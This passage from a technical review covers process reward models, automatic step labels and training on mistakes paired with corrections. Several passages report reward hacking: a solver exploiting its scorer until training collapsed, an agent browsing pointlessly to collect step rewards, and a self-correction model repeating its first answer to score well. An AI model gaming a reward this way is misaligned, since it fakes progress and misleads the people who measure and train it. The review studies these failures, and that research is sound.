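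In one such failure from the paper, the scorer missed a mistake in a nearly correct solution. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution correctly gives 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, but counts only 5 favourable ones, one for each colour. Once Alice's ball has arrived, Bob has two balls of that colour and can return either, so the count should be doubled to 10, which makes the answer 1/3 instead of 1/6.

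To measure how much this selection helped, the team again used its large scorer as the labeller. A small scorer, trained on one solution per problem, rated 1,000 solutions to each problem. At least 80% of each training set consisted of the wrong answers that the small scorer found most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing solutions that remained. Labelling solutions at random took about 2.6 times as much data to reach the same performance. The largest selected dataset fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because it used a fifth of the available solutions and so lost variety. Retraining the small scorer between rounds was unstable and did not improve the results further.

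This is the most direct early test of the idea that near misses make good training material, and its result supported the idea. It held the type of feedback fixed and varied only which attempts received it. Still, a convincing failure isn't always a near miss, since a solution can misread the question in its first line and continue plausibly from there. The comparison with random sampling also didn't hold the share of wrong answers fixed, so some of the saving may have come from labelling more failures, convincing or not. The model being trained was again the scorer, and a solver might benefit less from seeing its most convincing mistakes marked, because it would still have to find the right step.

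Choosing convincing wrong answers requires knowing the right answer in advance. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) avoids this requirement. It trains several scorers together and requests labels for solutions where the scorers are uncertain about a step before the first error they predict.

Both early projects tried to collect corrections, but neither managed it at scale. Uesato and colleagues first asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step. Some annotators wrote the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right to imitate. Others steered the solution back towards the reference answer even when the model had started on a different, valid route. Agreement between annotators was also hard to measure. In the first phase of OpenAI's PRM800K, labellers could write their own step when all the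 model's suggestions were wrong. After that, the model often added reasonable remarks that made no progress, or went wrong again and needed constant help. OpenAI then had labellers mark complete solutions instead, stopping at the first error.

### Step scores as a training reward

The OpenAI team had left using its scorers to train a solver for later work. Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They trained scorers on PRM800K and used them to reward a small solver, OPT-1.3B, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Step scores raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 33% in relative terms but lowered it on MATH. A reward model that gave each solution a single score instead raised accuracy on MATH by about 18% and lowered it on GSM8K. These results are surprising because the step labels came from MATH problems.

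The experiment is weaker evidence about locating errors than the paper's title suggests. Pan and colleagues combined the step scores into one reward at the end of each solution, so the solver never received separate feedback on its steps. Of the four ways they tried to combine the scores, the maximum worked best on GSM8K. It rewards a solution for its single best step, so the handshake near miss would receive 0.98 despite its false conclusion. The minimum, which penalises the worst step, lowered accuracy on both sets of problems. Their single-score model also wasn't a pure outcome model, since it was trained on whether a solution contained any faulty step. The solver was also very weak. When they trained it on only one of the two sets with the product rule, it solved fewer than 3% of the problems in either, so large relative changes may reflect only a few more right answers.

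Researchers have since changed how step scores are used in training. The review *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that adding up the scores can reward a solver for padding its work with safe steps. To avoid this, *Stop Summation* (2025) values each point in a solution by the lowest-scoring step still to come. Gadetsky and colleagues used this method to train solvers with their two scorers. With the scorer based on human labels, a solver with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 45.8% on three sets of problems, compared with 43.2% for training on final answers. After that measurement, the solver learned to exploit the scorer and training collapsed. Training a larger solver with the same scorer collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, too soon to evaluate. Training was stable for both solvers with the scorer that had seen no labels. The two scorers had been equally good at choosing solutions,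 so those results did not predict the difference in training.

Step rewards can also come from reference solutions instead of a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared each calculation that a model wrote with the calculations in GSM8K's reference solutions. No person marked the model's steps. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The researchers used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

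| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Final answer only | 53.75% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.30% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.40% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% |
| Steps only | 63.73% |

Step rewards beat outcome rewards by ten points, a gap too large to come from the choice of test questions. It could still be due to chance in training, because Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. The gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret, since that model answered without writing out its steps. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to write them at all.

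Matching a reference is also a crude test of reasoning. Someone who counts the handshakes as 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 would lose credit if the reference used 4 × 3 ÷ 2. Although the abstract reports more valid reasoning from step rewards, the detailed results show the opposite for the model trained on steps alone. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. Its solutions were also further from the reference length and often contradicted themselves. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps produced sound solutions 60% of the time. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they illustrate that a reward for individual calculations doesn't require them to form a coherent argument.

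## Step labels computed without human annotators

A program can check final answers at almost no cost, but labeling steps by hand requires people who understand the mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived step labels from answer checks. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many of the finished solutions reached the known answer. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels, after the general term for estimating a quantity by repeated random sampling.

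### Eight continuations from each step

Suppose a model has written the handshake near miss, and another model, the completer, continues it eight times from each point. The counts in this table are made up.

| Text that the completer continues | Continuations that reach 6 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 4 of 8 | – | – |
| Up to step 1: each person shakes hands with 3 others | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
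| Up to step 2: 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Up to step 3: so there are 12 handshakes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 if none do. A wrong step can get a good label if the completer repairs it later. Step 3, for example, is false, but its hard label is 1 because one continuation corrected the double counting by halving the total.

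The method also rejects some correct steps. On a very hard problem, the completer may fail all eight times from a correct step, so the step scores zero. If its chance of success from that step is 5%, this happens 66% of the time. Running 32 continuations would lower the figure to 19%, but it would also make false approvals more common. If the completer repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, that step gets a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases with eight continuations and in 97% of cases with 32.

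Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were right for 86% of the steps, and accuracy fell as they added more continuations. The labels were also worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions it was labelling, so the method works best on problems that the completer can already solve.

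Even so, the labels were useful. The team trained scorers on about 440,000 solutions and used them to choose among 256 attempts at each problem in a MATH test set. With a 67-billion-parameter solver, the choice was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. Using the scores as a reward after each step raised a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. On MATH, the automatic labels also led to better choices than PRM800K's human labels. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data, written by models more like the solver.

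### Correct, promising and improving steps

The two mistakes arise because the method measures something other than correctness. Three properties of a step are easy to confuse:

- A correct step is true given the steps before it.
- A promising step is one from which a model often reaches the right answer.
- An improving step makes the right answer more likely than it was before the step.

In the table, step 2 is correct and fairly promising, but it lowers the success rate from 6 in 8 to 4 in 8, perhaps because the completer sometimes stops at the total of 12. A step that restates the question is correct but doesn't raise the success rate. A slip in an easy problem is incorrect but still promising if the model usually catches it. Unlike correctness, whether a step is promising or improving also depends on which completer continues from it.

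Human annotators try to mark whether each step is correct, while Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. Zhang and colleagues showed that this difference affects how to combine step scores. Multiplying them makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. But a Monte Carlo score already estimates the whole solution's chance of success, so multiplying several counts the same risk repeatedly. For scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked best for choosing solutions.

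### Scoring progress instead of promise

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that step rewards should measure how much each step improves the chance of success. Their example is a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. One partial solution starts out strong, but its next step lowers the chance of success by 0.05. Another starts out weaker, and its next step raises the chance by 0.20. The search keeps the first and drops the second because its score credits the new step with the good work done before it.

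Their reward for progress is the advantage of a step:

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before the step.

Outcome-reward training already pushes a policy towards steps that raise its own success rate, so measuring a step's progress with the policy's own continuations gives, on average, the same update again. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimate progress with a different model, which they call the prover, and add a multiple of that estimate to the outcome reward.

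A very strong prover doesn't help, because it can solve the problem from anywhere and no step changes its chances. A very weak one fails from everywhere. One way to build a prover of intermediate strength is to give the policy K attempts and keep the best, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. Take two steps from which the policy succeeds 5% and 20% of the time:

| Attempts (K) | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
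|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 40 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99.9% | 19 points |

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used progress scores to guide a search, where K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. According to their theorem, a prover also helps more when its progress scores vary more across the steps the policy might take, provided it doesn't rank those steps very differently from the policy.

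Training with progress scores raised the accuracy of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by over 7 points more than training with an outcome reward model did, and the models reached a given accuracy about six times faster. Earlier attempts with automatic step rewards had gained only 1–2%. The smaller model was the best prover for both policies, but each policy soon surpassed it, so the policies weren't just copying a better solver. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, because the reward strengthens useful steps in failed attempts, while outcome rewards would discourage them.

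They also stated that correctness was not the aim, since a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. That is reasonable if only the final answer matters, but it does not ensure that the reasoning will be sound.

### Testing whether a scorer can find the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024), the error-finding benchmark from the previous section, tests correctness directly. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and the result is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on solutions with an error and b on solutions without one:

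F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b).

A scorer that approves nearly everything gets a low F1 score. On the hardest set of problems, a scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data approved 95% of the sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors. The average of those two figures is about 50, but the F1 score is 7.7.

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on human labels and on Monte Carlo labels. They trained another on labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model, which judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions that had Monte Carlo labels. The table lists the F1 scores by problem set, from easiest to hardest.

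| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems but far worse than the other labels on olympiad problems. This is expected if the quality of Monte Carlo labels depends on how often the completer can finish the problem.

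Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. About 40% remained, and a scorer trained on them did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer that they later trained on filtered data reached 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge. Two unreliable labellers that make different mistakes can thus produce better labels together than either does alone.

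Other researchers have tried to clean up automatic labels with little outside help. *SCAN* (2025) trains the scorer to tolerate noise in Monte Carlo labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores on *ProcessBench* for a scorer trained on automatic pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

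### Step rewards hidden in an outcome model

Monte Carlo labelling is expensive, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. A family of methods that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls implicit avoids them altogether. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model to predict outcomes, but builds its prediction from word probabilities. The reward for a step is

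β × [log π_scorer(step | text so far) − log π_reference(step | text so far)],

where β is a constant and the reference is another language model, such as the scorer before training. These rewards add up to the score of the whole solution. Training makes that total high when the final answer is right and low when it is wrong, and each step's share of the total then serves as its reward.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) applies this idea while the solver is learning. It derives step rewards from the outcomes of fresh rollouts and combines them with the outcome rewards (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). PRIME works only with pass-or-fail outcomes, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains the scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other.

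Training on outcomes rewards only a correct total, and many sets of step rewards have the same total, so the reward for any one step may be wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* used implicit rewards to select solutions to MATH problems and found no further benefit from adding step-level data. But when *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained an implicit scorer on 197,000 solutions, it reached an F1 score of only 41.5 at locating errors on *ProcessBench*. The same 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 without any such training when asked to judge the steps in words.

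### Why DeepSeek left step scores out of R1

DeepSeek, where some of the *Math-Shepherd* team worked, tried process reward models without success while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and decided against them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned scorer tends to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but thought their benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

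Work from 2026 weakens the first two objections in some settings. In planning problems and tasks where a model acts on its surroundings, each action is a natural step. Language models have also become much better at judging reasoning.

### Labels from a planning program

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated labels from puzzles and logistics problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, stacking blocks and routing deliveries. Because these problems have formal rules, a planning program can find the shortest solution from any position and grade every possible move:

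- 0 if the rules forbid the move;
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable;
- 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier position;
- 0.75 if it is valid but not the best;
- 1 if it belongs to a shortest solution.

The grades therefore combine correctness (whether the move is allowed) with progress (whether it leads towards the goal), and neither depends on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer. The dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems.

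Adding Pisano and Navigli's data to existing training data raised scores on *ProcessBench* by a relative average of 13.4%. Most of that gain came from one scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, which rose from 30.4 to 44.0. The other three gained between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Gains were more even on questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, where scorers trained on human labels rose by 6 to 10 points. Pisano and Navigli didn't compare this with adding the same amount of other data, so some of the benefit may come from extra training. They also didn't use the scorers to train a solver.

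### A judge trained only on outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* introduces Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in words, marks each step, and then predicts whether the answer is right. The model's reward depends only on that prediction. The researchers used GRPO, which gives the same advantage to every word in the model's output, so training reinforces or discourages the step marks together with the prediction.

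Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on *ProcessBench* from 60.3 to 85.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 with a prompt and no special training. In a separate comparison, a model that wrote out its reasoning before marking gained 13.9 points, while one that gave only the marks gained 0.7.

However, models that get better at predicting whether a solution is right don't always get better at marking its steps. One model quickly learned to predict outcomes, but its marking of steps peaked early and then got worse. The TIPS researchers suggest that it had learned a shortcut for detecting that a solution was wrong without locating the error. Gains were also smaller on records of AI agents using tools, where the best model's accuracy in locating the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A tool-using agent can fail because it never looked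 something up, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

### Asking whether each action helped

For agents, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Their method, DM-PRM, shows it the full record of an attempt and asks of each action whether it made progress towards the goal. Training then adds the answer to the GRPO advantage:

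new advantage = GRPO advantage + w × (p − mean p) ÷ standard deviation of p,

where p is the probability of "yes" and w is a weight. On household tasks, the mean covers every step in a group of eight attempts at the same task. The extra term is available even when all eight fail, as they did in 9 of the first 16 household tasks and 14 of the first 16 online shopping tasks.

After training with the step scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded at 90.0% of text-based household tasks, compared with 66.3% after training with GRPO alone. In rooms it had never seen, the success rates were 92.9% and 63.7%. On a simulated shopping site, they were 72.2% and 59.1%.

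Comparing all steps to one average also caused a problem in the shopping tasks. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching scored 0.46. Training on this difference taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases.

These gains don't come from outcomes alone. The decision model is given the outcome of each attempt, but on household tasks an action with no effect scored about the same in successes and failures. The question also includes human advice about what counts as progress, such as opening a place not yet searched or picking up an object that the task needs. When the researchers replaced the model with a simple rule that approved any new action with an effect, the agent learned to look around pointlessly and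 performed worse than with GRPO alone. The experiments cover only two kinds of task and one small agent, so they don't show how much a capable agent would gain.

### Where the information comes from

Implicit rewards divide each final mark among the steps without adding any new observations, so the division is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Monte Carlo labels add observations, because every continuation from a chosen point produces a new outcome. But if the policy generates the continuations itself, these outcomes only estimate more precisely what ordinary outcome training would eventually learn. Using a different completer or prover adds information about what another model can do from the same point.

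The information about steps in TIPS seems to have come mainly from the model's earlier training, as it does with any judge model, even though TIPS looks like the strongest case for getting step labels from outcomes. Its 3,200 pass-or-fail marks carry at most one bit each, or 400 bytes in total, which is far too little to teach a model which steps are valid in olympiad mathematics. The model must have learned most of this already, and training on outcome rewards led it to use that knowledge when judging. In the planning dataset, the information about steps came from formal rules.

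The source of a step label matters most when a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. One example is the earlier learner who believes in one handshake per person and is asked about three people. Continuations from that rule will usually reach 3, the right answer, so Monte Carlo labeling marks the faulty step as correct. Such cases are common in hard mathematics. In *ProcessBench*, the share of right answers with a faulty step rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set.

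On these solutions, a scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the faulty step only 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for human labels and 53.9% for Monte Carlo labels filtered by a judge. Several other publicly available scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they had largely learned to check the answer. Step labels derived from outcomes can make a solver more accurate and help it learn faster, but they are poor at detecting the unsound reasoning that outcome labels also miss. That requires a person, a judge model or a set of rules that can evaluate the step itself.

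## Mistakes paired with their corrections as training data

Even when a label correctly marks a step as wrong, the learner must still work out what should replace it. A dataset that pairs each mistake with its correction supplies the replacement and lets the learner compare the two. In 1970 Patrick Winston built a program that used such comparisons to learn what an arch is from a handful of examples.

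### Learning what an arch is

In a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston explained the program step by step. The teacher first shows it a real arch, made of two upright blocks with a third resting on them. The program describes the parts and how they relate, but has not yet identified which details matter. It uses each further example to determine whether one of those details matters.

| What the teacher shows next | Is it an arch? | What the program concludes |
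|---|---|---|
| The uprights no longer support the top | No | The uprights must support the top |
| The uprights touch each other | No | The uprights must not touch |
| The top is red instead of white | Yes | The top can be red or white |
| The top is blue | Yes | The top can be any colour (if there are only three) |
| The top is a wedge instead of a brick | Yes | The top can be a brick or a wedge |

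Winston called the two non-arches near misses because their descriptions hardly differ from that of an arch. Near misses always narrow the concept, and further examples of arches always widen it.

A far miss would teach the program much less. Suppose the teacher shows a pile in which the uprights touch and the top lies on the ground. Either fault, or both, could be the reason it isn't an arch. If a non-arch differs from the model in k ways, there are 2^k − 1 possible sets of disqualifying differences, or 1 for a single difference and 1,023 for ten. This is the credit assignment problem again, and a near miss avoids it because it differs from the model in only one way.

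Whether a miss is near depends on how the learner describes it. Winston's descriptions left out the blocks' height and material, so a teacher could not have used them to explain that an arch mustn't be made of something soft. The method also needed a teacher who knew which example to show next. Later programs relaxed that requirement. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, found that analysing near misses improved a program's learning from drawings. The program's successor, described in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015), found the near misses by itself.

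### Editing a text until its label changes

Modern language models learn from text rather than lists of parts and relations, so researchers tried to isolate the important feature by editing the text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, both positive and negative, while making only the necessary changes. One editor changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers call these pairs of original and edited reviews counterfactually augmented data.

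The edits break misleading associations. In the original reviews, "horror" was a sign of a negative review and "romantic" of a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so a negative review of a horror film became a positive review of the same horror film. In the combined data, "horror" appears about equally often under both labels, so relying on it doesn't help a classifier.

A simple classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews judged 80% of unseen original reviews correctly but only 51% of edited ones, which is no better than guessing, so near-identical pairs are useful for testing as well as training. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts write small groups of such variations, called contrast sets, to check whether a model's answer changes when it should. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization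 Than Unaugmented Data*, note that for most datasets each variation took an expert one to three minutes.

Kaushik and colleagues measured the effect on training by comparing models trained on the same number of reviews, about 3,400. The table shows the results for BERT, the strongest language model they used.

| Test set | Original reviews only | Originals and their edited versions |
|---|---|---|
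| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Models trained on the paired data were slightly less accurate on the familiar kind of review but four or five points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds. Across five types of model and the three unfamiliar sources, training on the paired data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

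Huang and colleagues did not find this benefit on natural language inference, another task from the same project. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They compared a model trained on 8,300 original and edited examples with one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, testing both on sentences from other kinds of writing. The model trained on edited data did no better, and it did worse when they added the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged. They suspect that editors often created contradictions by inserting a negative word, and so strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction that the data was supposed to remove. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

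### An edit can hide the features it leaves alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained why the results were mixed. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing the second sentence from "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The number of children matters as much as the verb, since changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction. But "two" now appears under both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the model learns to ignore it.

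In a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, the effect of the edits depends on which features the editors change. If they change every feature that really determines the label, the misleading features get a weight of zero and the classifier is as robust as it can be. If they change only some of those features, the ones they leave alone also get a weight of zero. When the edited features carry too little of the real signal, the classifier is worse than one trained without edits.

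Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained a model on one type at a time. A model trained on pairs in which the editor had only inserted words was right on 79.3% of new pairs of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. But it was less accurate than the ordinary model on pairs that differed by a replaced word (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on pairs that differed by a negation (55.0% compared with 69.3%). Mixing more types of edit into a training set of the same size improved accuracy on unfamiliar text.

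This may also explain why film reviews worked better. A review is long and expresses its opinion in many places, so an editor has to change several of them. When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter. An inference example is a sentence or two, and changing one word is often enough. So larger edits are sometimes better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews, which in some settings beat even people's minimal edits.

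All these experiments trained classifiers on texts whose labels depend on a few words, but the same problem can arise with reasoning. If every corrected solution in a dataset fixes a double count, a model may learn to check for double counting and little else.

### Two solutions that part at one step

When the model writes solutions instead of labels, trainers can show it a better and a worse version and train it to prefer the better one. A standard way to do this is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair, it minimises

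loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))]).

Here π is the probability the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one.

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) paired individual wrong steps with corrected ones. They found the first error in a failed solution, had the model continue from just before it, and kept the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to prefer that step to the wrong one, given the problem and the correct steps before it. This training improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

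The shared steps drop out of the calculation. For the handshake near miss and its corrected version,

log π(solution) = log π(steps 1 and 2) + log π(step 3 | steps 1 and 2).

The first term is the same for both solutions, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. The loss therefore neither rewards nor penalises steps 1 and 2, whereas GRPO would have penalised them along with the false conclusion.

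This precision has a drawback, because the loss depends only on how the ratio between the two steps' probabilities changes. Suppose the model initially writes the correct third step 10% of the time and the false one 40% of the time. Training could reduce these to 5% and 4%. The correct step is now half as likely as before, but the false one is a tenth as likely, so with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The loss does not determine what the model writes the other 91% of the time.

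A model also has little to learn from pairs that are almost identical. If the two versions of step 3 are "So there are 6 handshakes" and "So there are 12 handshakes", the opening words cancel as well, and nearly all the training signal goes toward preferring 6 to 12. The model could learn that preference without learning why 12 is wrong. A corrected step that begins "12 counts each handshake twice" is less similar to the mistake but contains the reason. Winston's program could learn from a single difference because its descriptions already expressed the relevant relation.

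*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (2024), by a team that included Amrith Setlur, the lead researcher on progress rewards, examined training on failed solutions. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone brought modest gains, and adding more of them could make a model worse, because a solution with a right answer may still contain irrelevant or faulty steps that the model learns to imitate. The team added failed solutions and contrasted individual steps by how much each changed the chance of success. This achieved the same accuracy as training on correct solutions alone with about eight times as much synthetic data.

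The eightfold figure covers data but not the computation needed to sample continuations and estimate the value of each step. The result depended on the contrast between steps. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones did not reliably help, as Winston's argument about far misses would predict, because two independent solutions differ in many ways unrelated to the error.

### Solutions that contain their own repairs

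A preference pair shows the model two alternatives, but a person working on a problem often writes down a mistake, notices it and corrects it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from solutions that include mistakes and their corrections, which they call retry data, than from error-free ones.

A program generated the word problems, which gave the researchers full control over the mistakes. Each problem involves quantities that depend on one another. The arithmetic is easy, but the quantities have to be calculated in an order that works. For example, if a school's total number of bags depends on the number of bags per studio, it is an error to start calculating the total before the number per studio. To create retry data, the program sometimes began a step with a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, added a marker for going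 back, and then wrote a correct step. With an error rate of p, it inserted a mistake with probability p, a second in the same place with probability p², and so on. This makes an average of p ÷ (1 − p) mistakes per correct step, or one at the highest rate used, 0.5.

The models all trained from scratch on the same amount of text, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. They trained on problems needing up to 15 operations, and the table shows their accuracy on problems needing 23. "Masked" means that the model was not trained to write the wrong words.

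| Error rate | Accuracy | Accuracy with mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% |

More mistakes led to better results on these problems. Masking changed average accuracy across all the tests by at most 0.2 points at a given error rate.

A model can train on many errors without learning to make them because, at an error rate of 0.2, the next step in the data is still correct 80% of the time, and the mistakes are spread over many different quantities. A model that usually writes the most likely continuation will therefore write a correct one. Models trained at this rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, compared with two to four times for models trained at 0.5 without masking.

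Detecting an error was much easier than repairing it. When a model trained only on flawless solutions started on the wrong quantity, its internal activity often reflected the mistake, and a small added detector could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be computed. Ye and colleagues used the detector to make the model erase a bad step and try again. On a version of the 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, while training on retry data raised it to about 95%. This suggests that the step labels described in earlier sections could be used to train the detector but wouldn't teach the model to repair its errors.

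Adding the skill afterwards was also hard. Ye and colleagues took models trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. At an error rate of 0.2, average accuracy over all tests went from 91.8% to between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings. Models trained on the same kind of data from the start reached 96.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took as much text as the original training, and using retry data from the start would have worked as well.

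Ye and colleagues concluded that developers should include corrections in the first stage of training. That conclusion is strongest for models like theirs, which had never seen a correction, but current language models have. The problems they used also have only one kind of error, and a program can detect exactly when it occurs.

Real solutions come with no such program, so the team also tried fake mistakes. They took a later step of a correct solution, started it too early, and then went back. This requires no understanding of the problem, and at error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 it raised average accuracy to about 95%. At 0.5, average accuracy fell to 74.6%, although genuine mistakes at that rate had given the best results of all. The drop probably occurred because some of the later steps were already possible when they were started, so the data trained the model to abandon valid work.

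### Learning to correct and learning to criticise

For real problems, trainers can have a stronger model write the corrections. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), An, Ma and colleagues collected wrong solutions from several language models and had GPT-4 identify the faulty step, explain it and finish the solution correctly. They then fine-tuned models on these corrections together with ordinary worked solutions. Their method, LeMa, gave better results than training on worked solutions alone, including when the two training sets were the same size.

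*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) left out the corrected solution. The model received a question with an answer of uncertain quality and learned to write a critique of that answer, using critiques from GPT-4o as training data. When tested, it answered questions directly, and it did better on mathematics benchmarks than models trained to imitate answers. Some of those models had imitated GPT-4o's own answers, so the gain is less likely to have come merely from copying a stronger model. A critique has to explain why a step fails, and predicting that explanation requires a model to represent more of the problem than predicting the next line of a good solution does.

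Neither method directly teaches a model to improve its own answers during use. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first fine-tuned a model on its own wrong attempts, each paired with a successful second attempt. The model learned little about correcting itself, for two reasons.

Fine-tuning on recorded mistakes and their corrections had two problems. First, the mistakes came from the model before fine-tuning. As training changed the model, it made different mistakes, and the corrections it had learned didn't fit them. Second, the model learned an easier way to score well. It gave its best answer on the first attempt, then repeated it with few or no changes. On the training data, this scores almost as well as real correction.

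Their remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts. In an initial stage, training rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempts close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by getting everything right at once. Training then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

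r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁),

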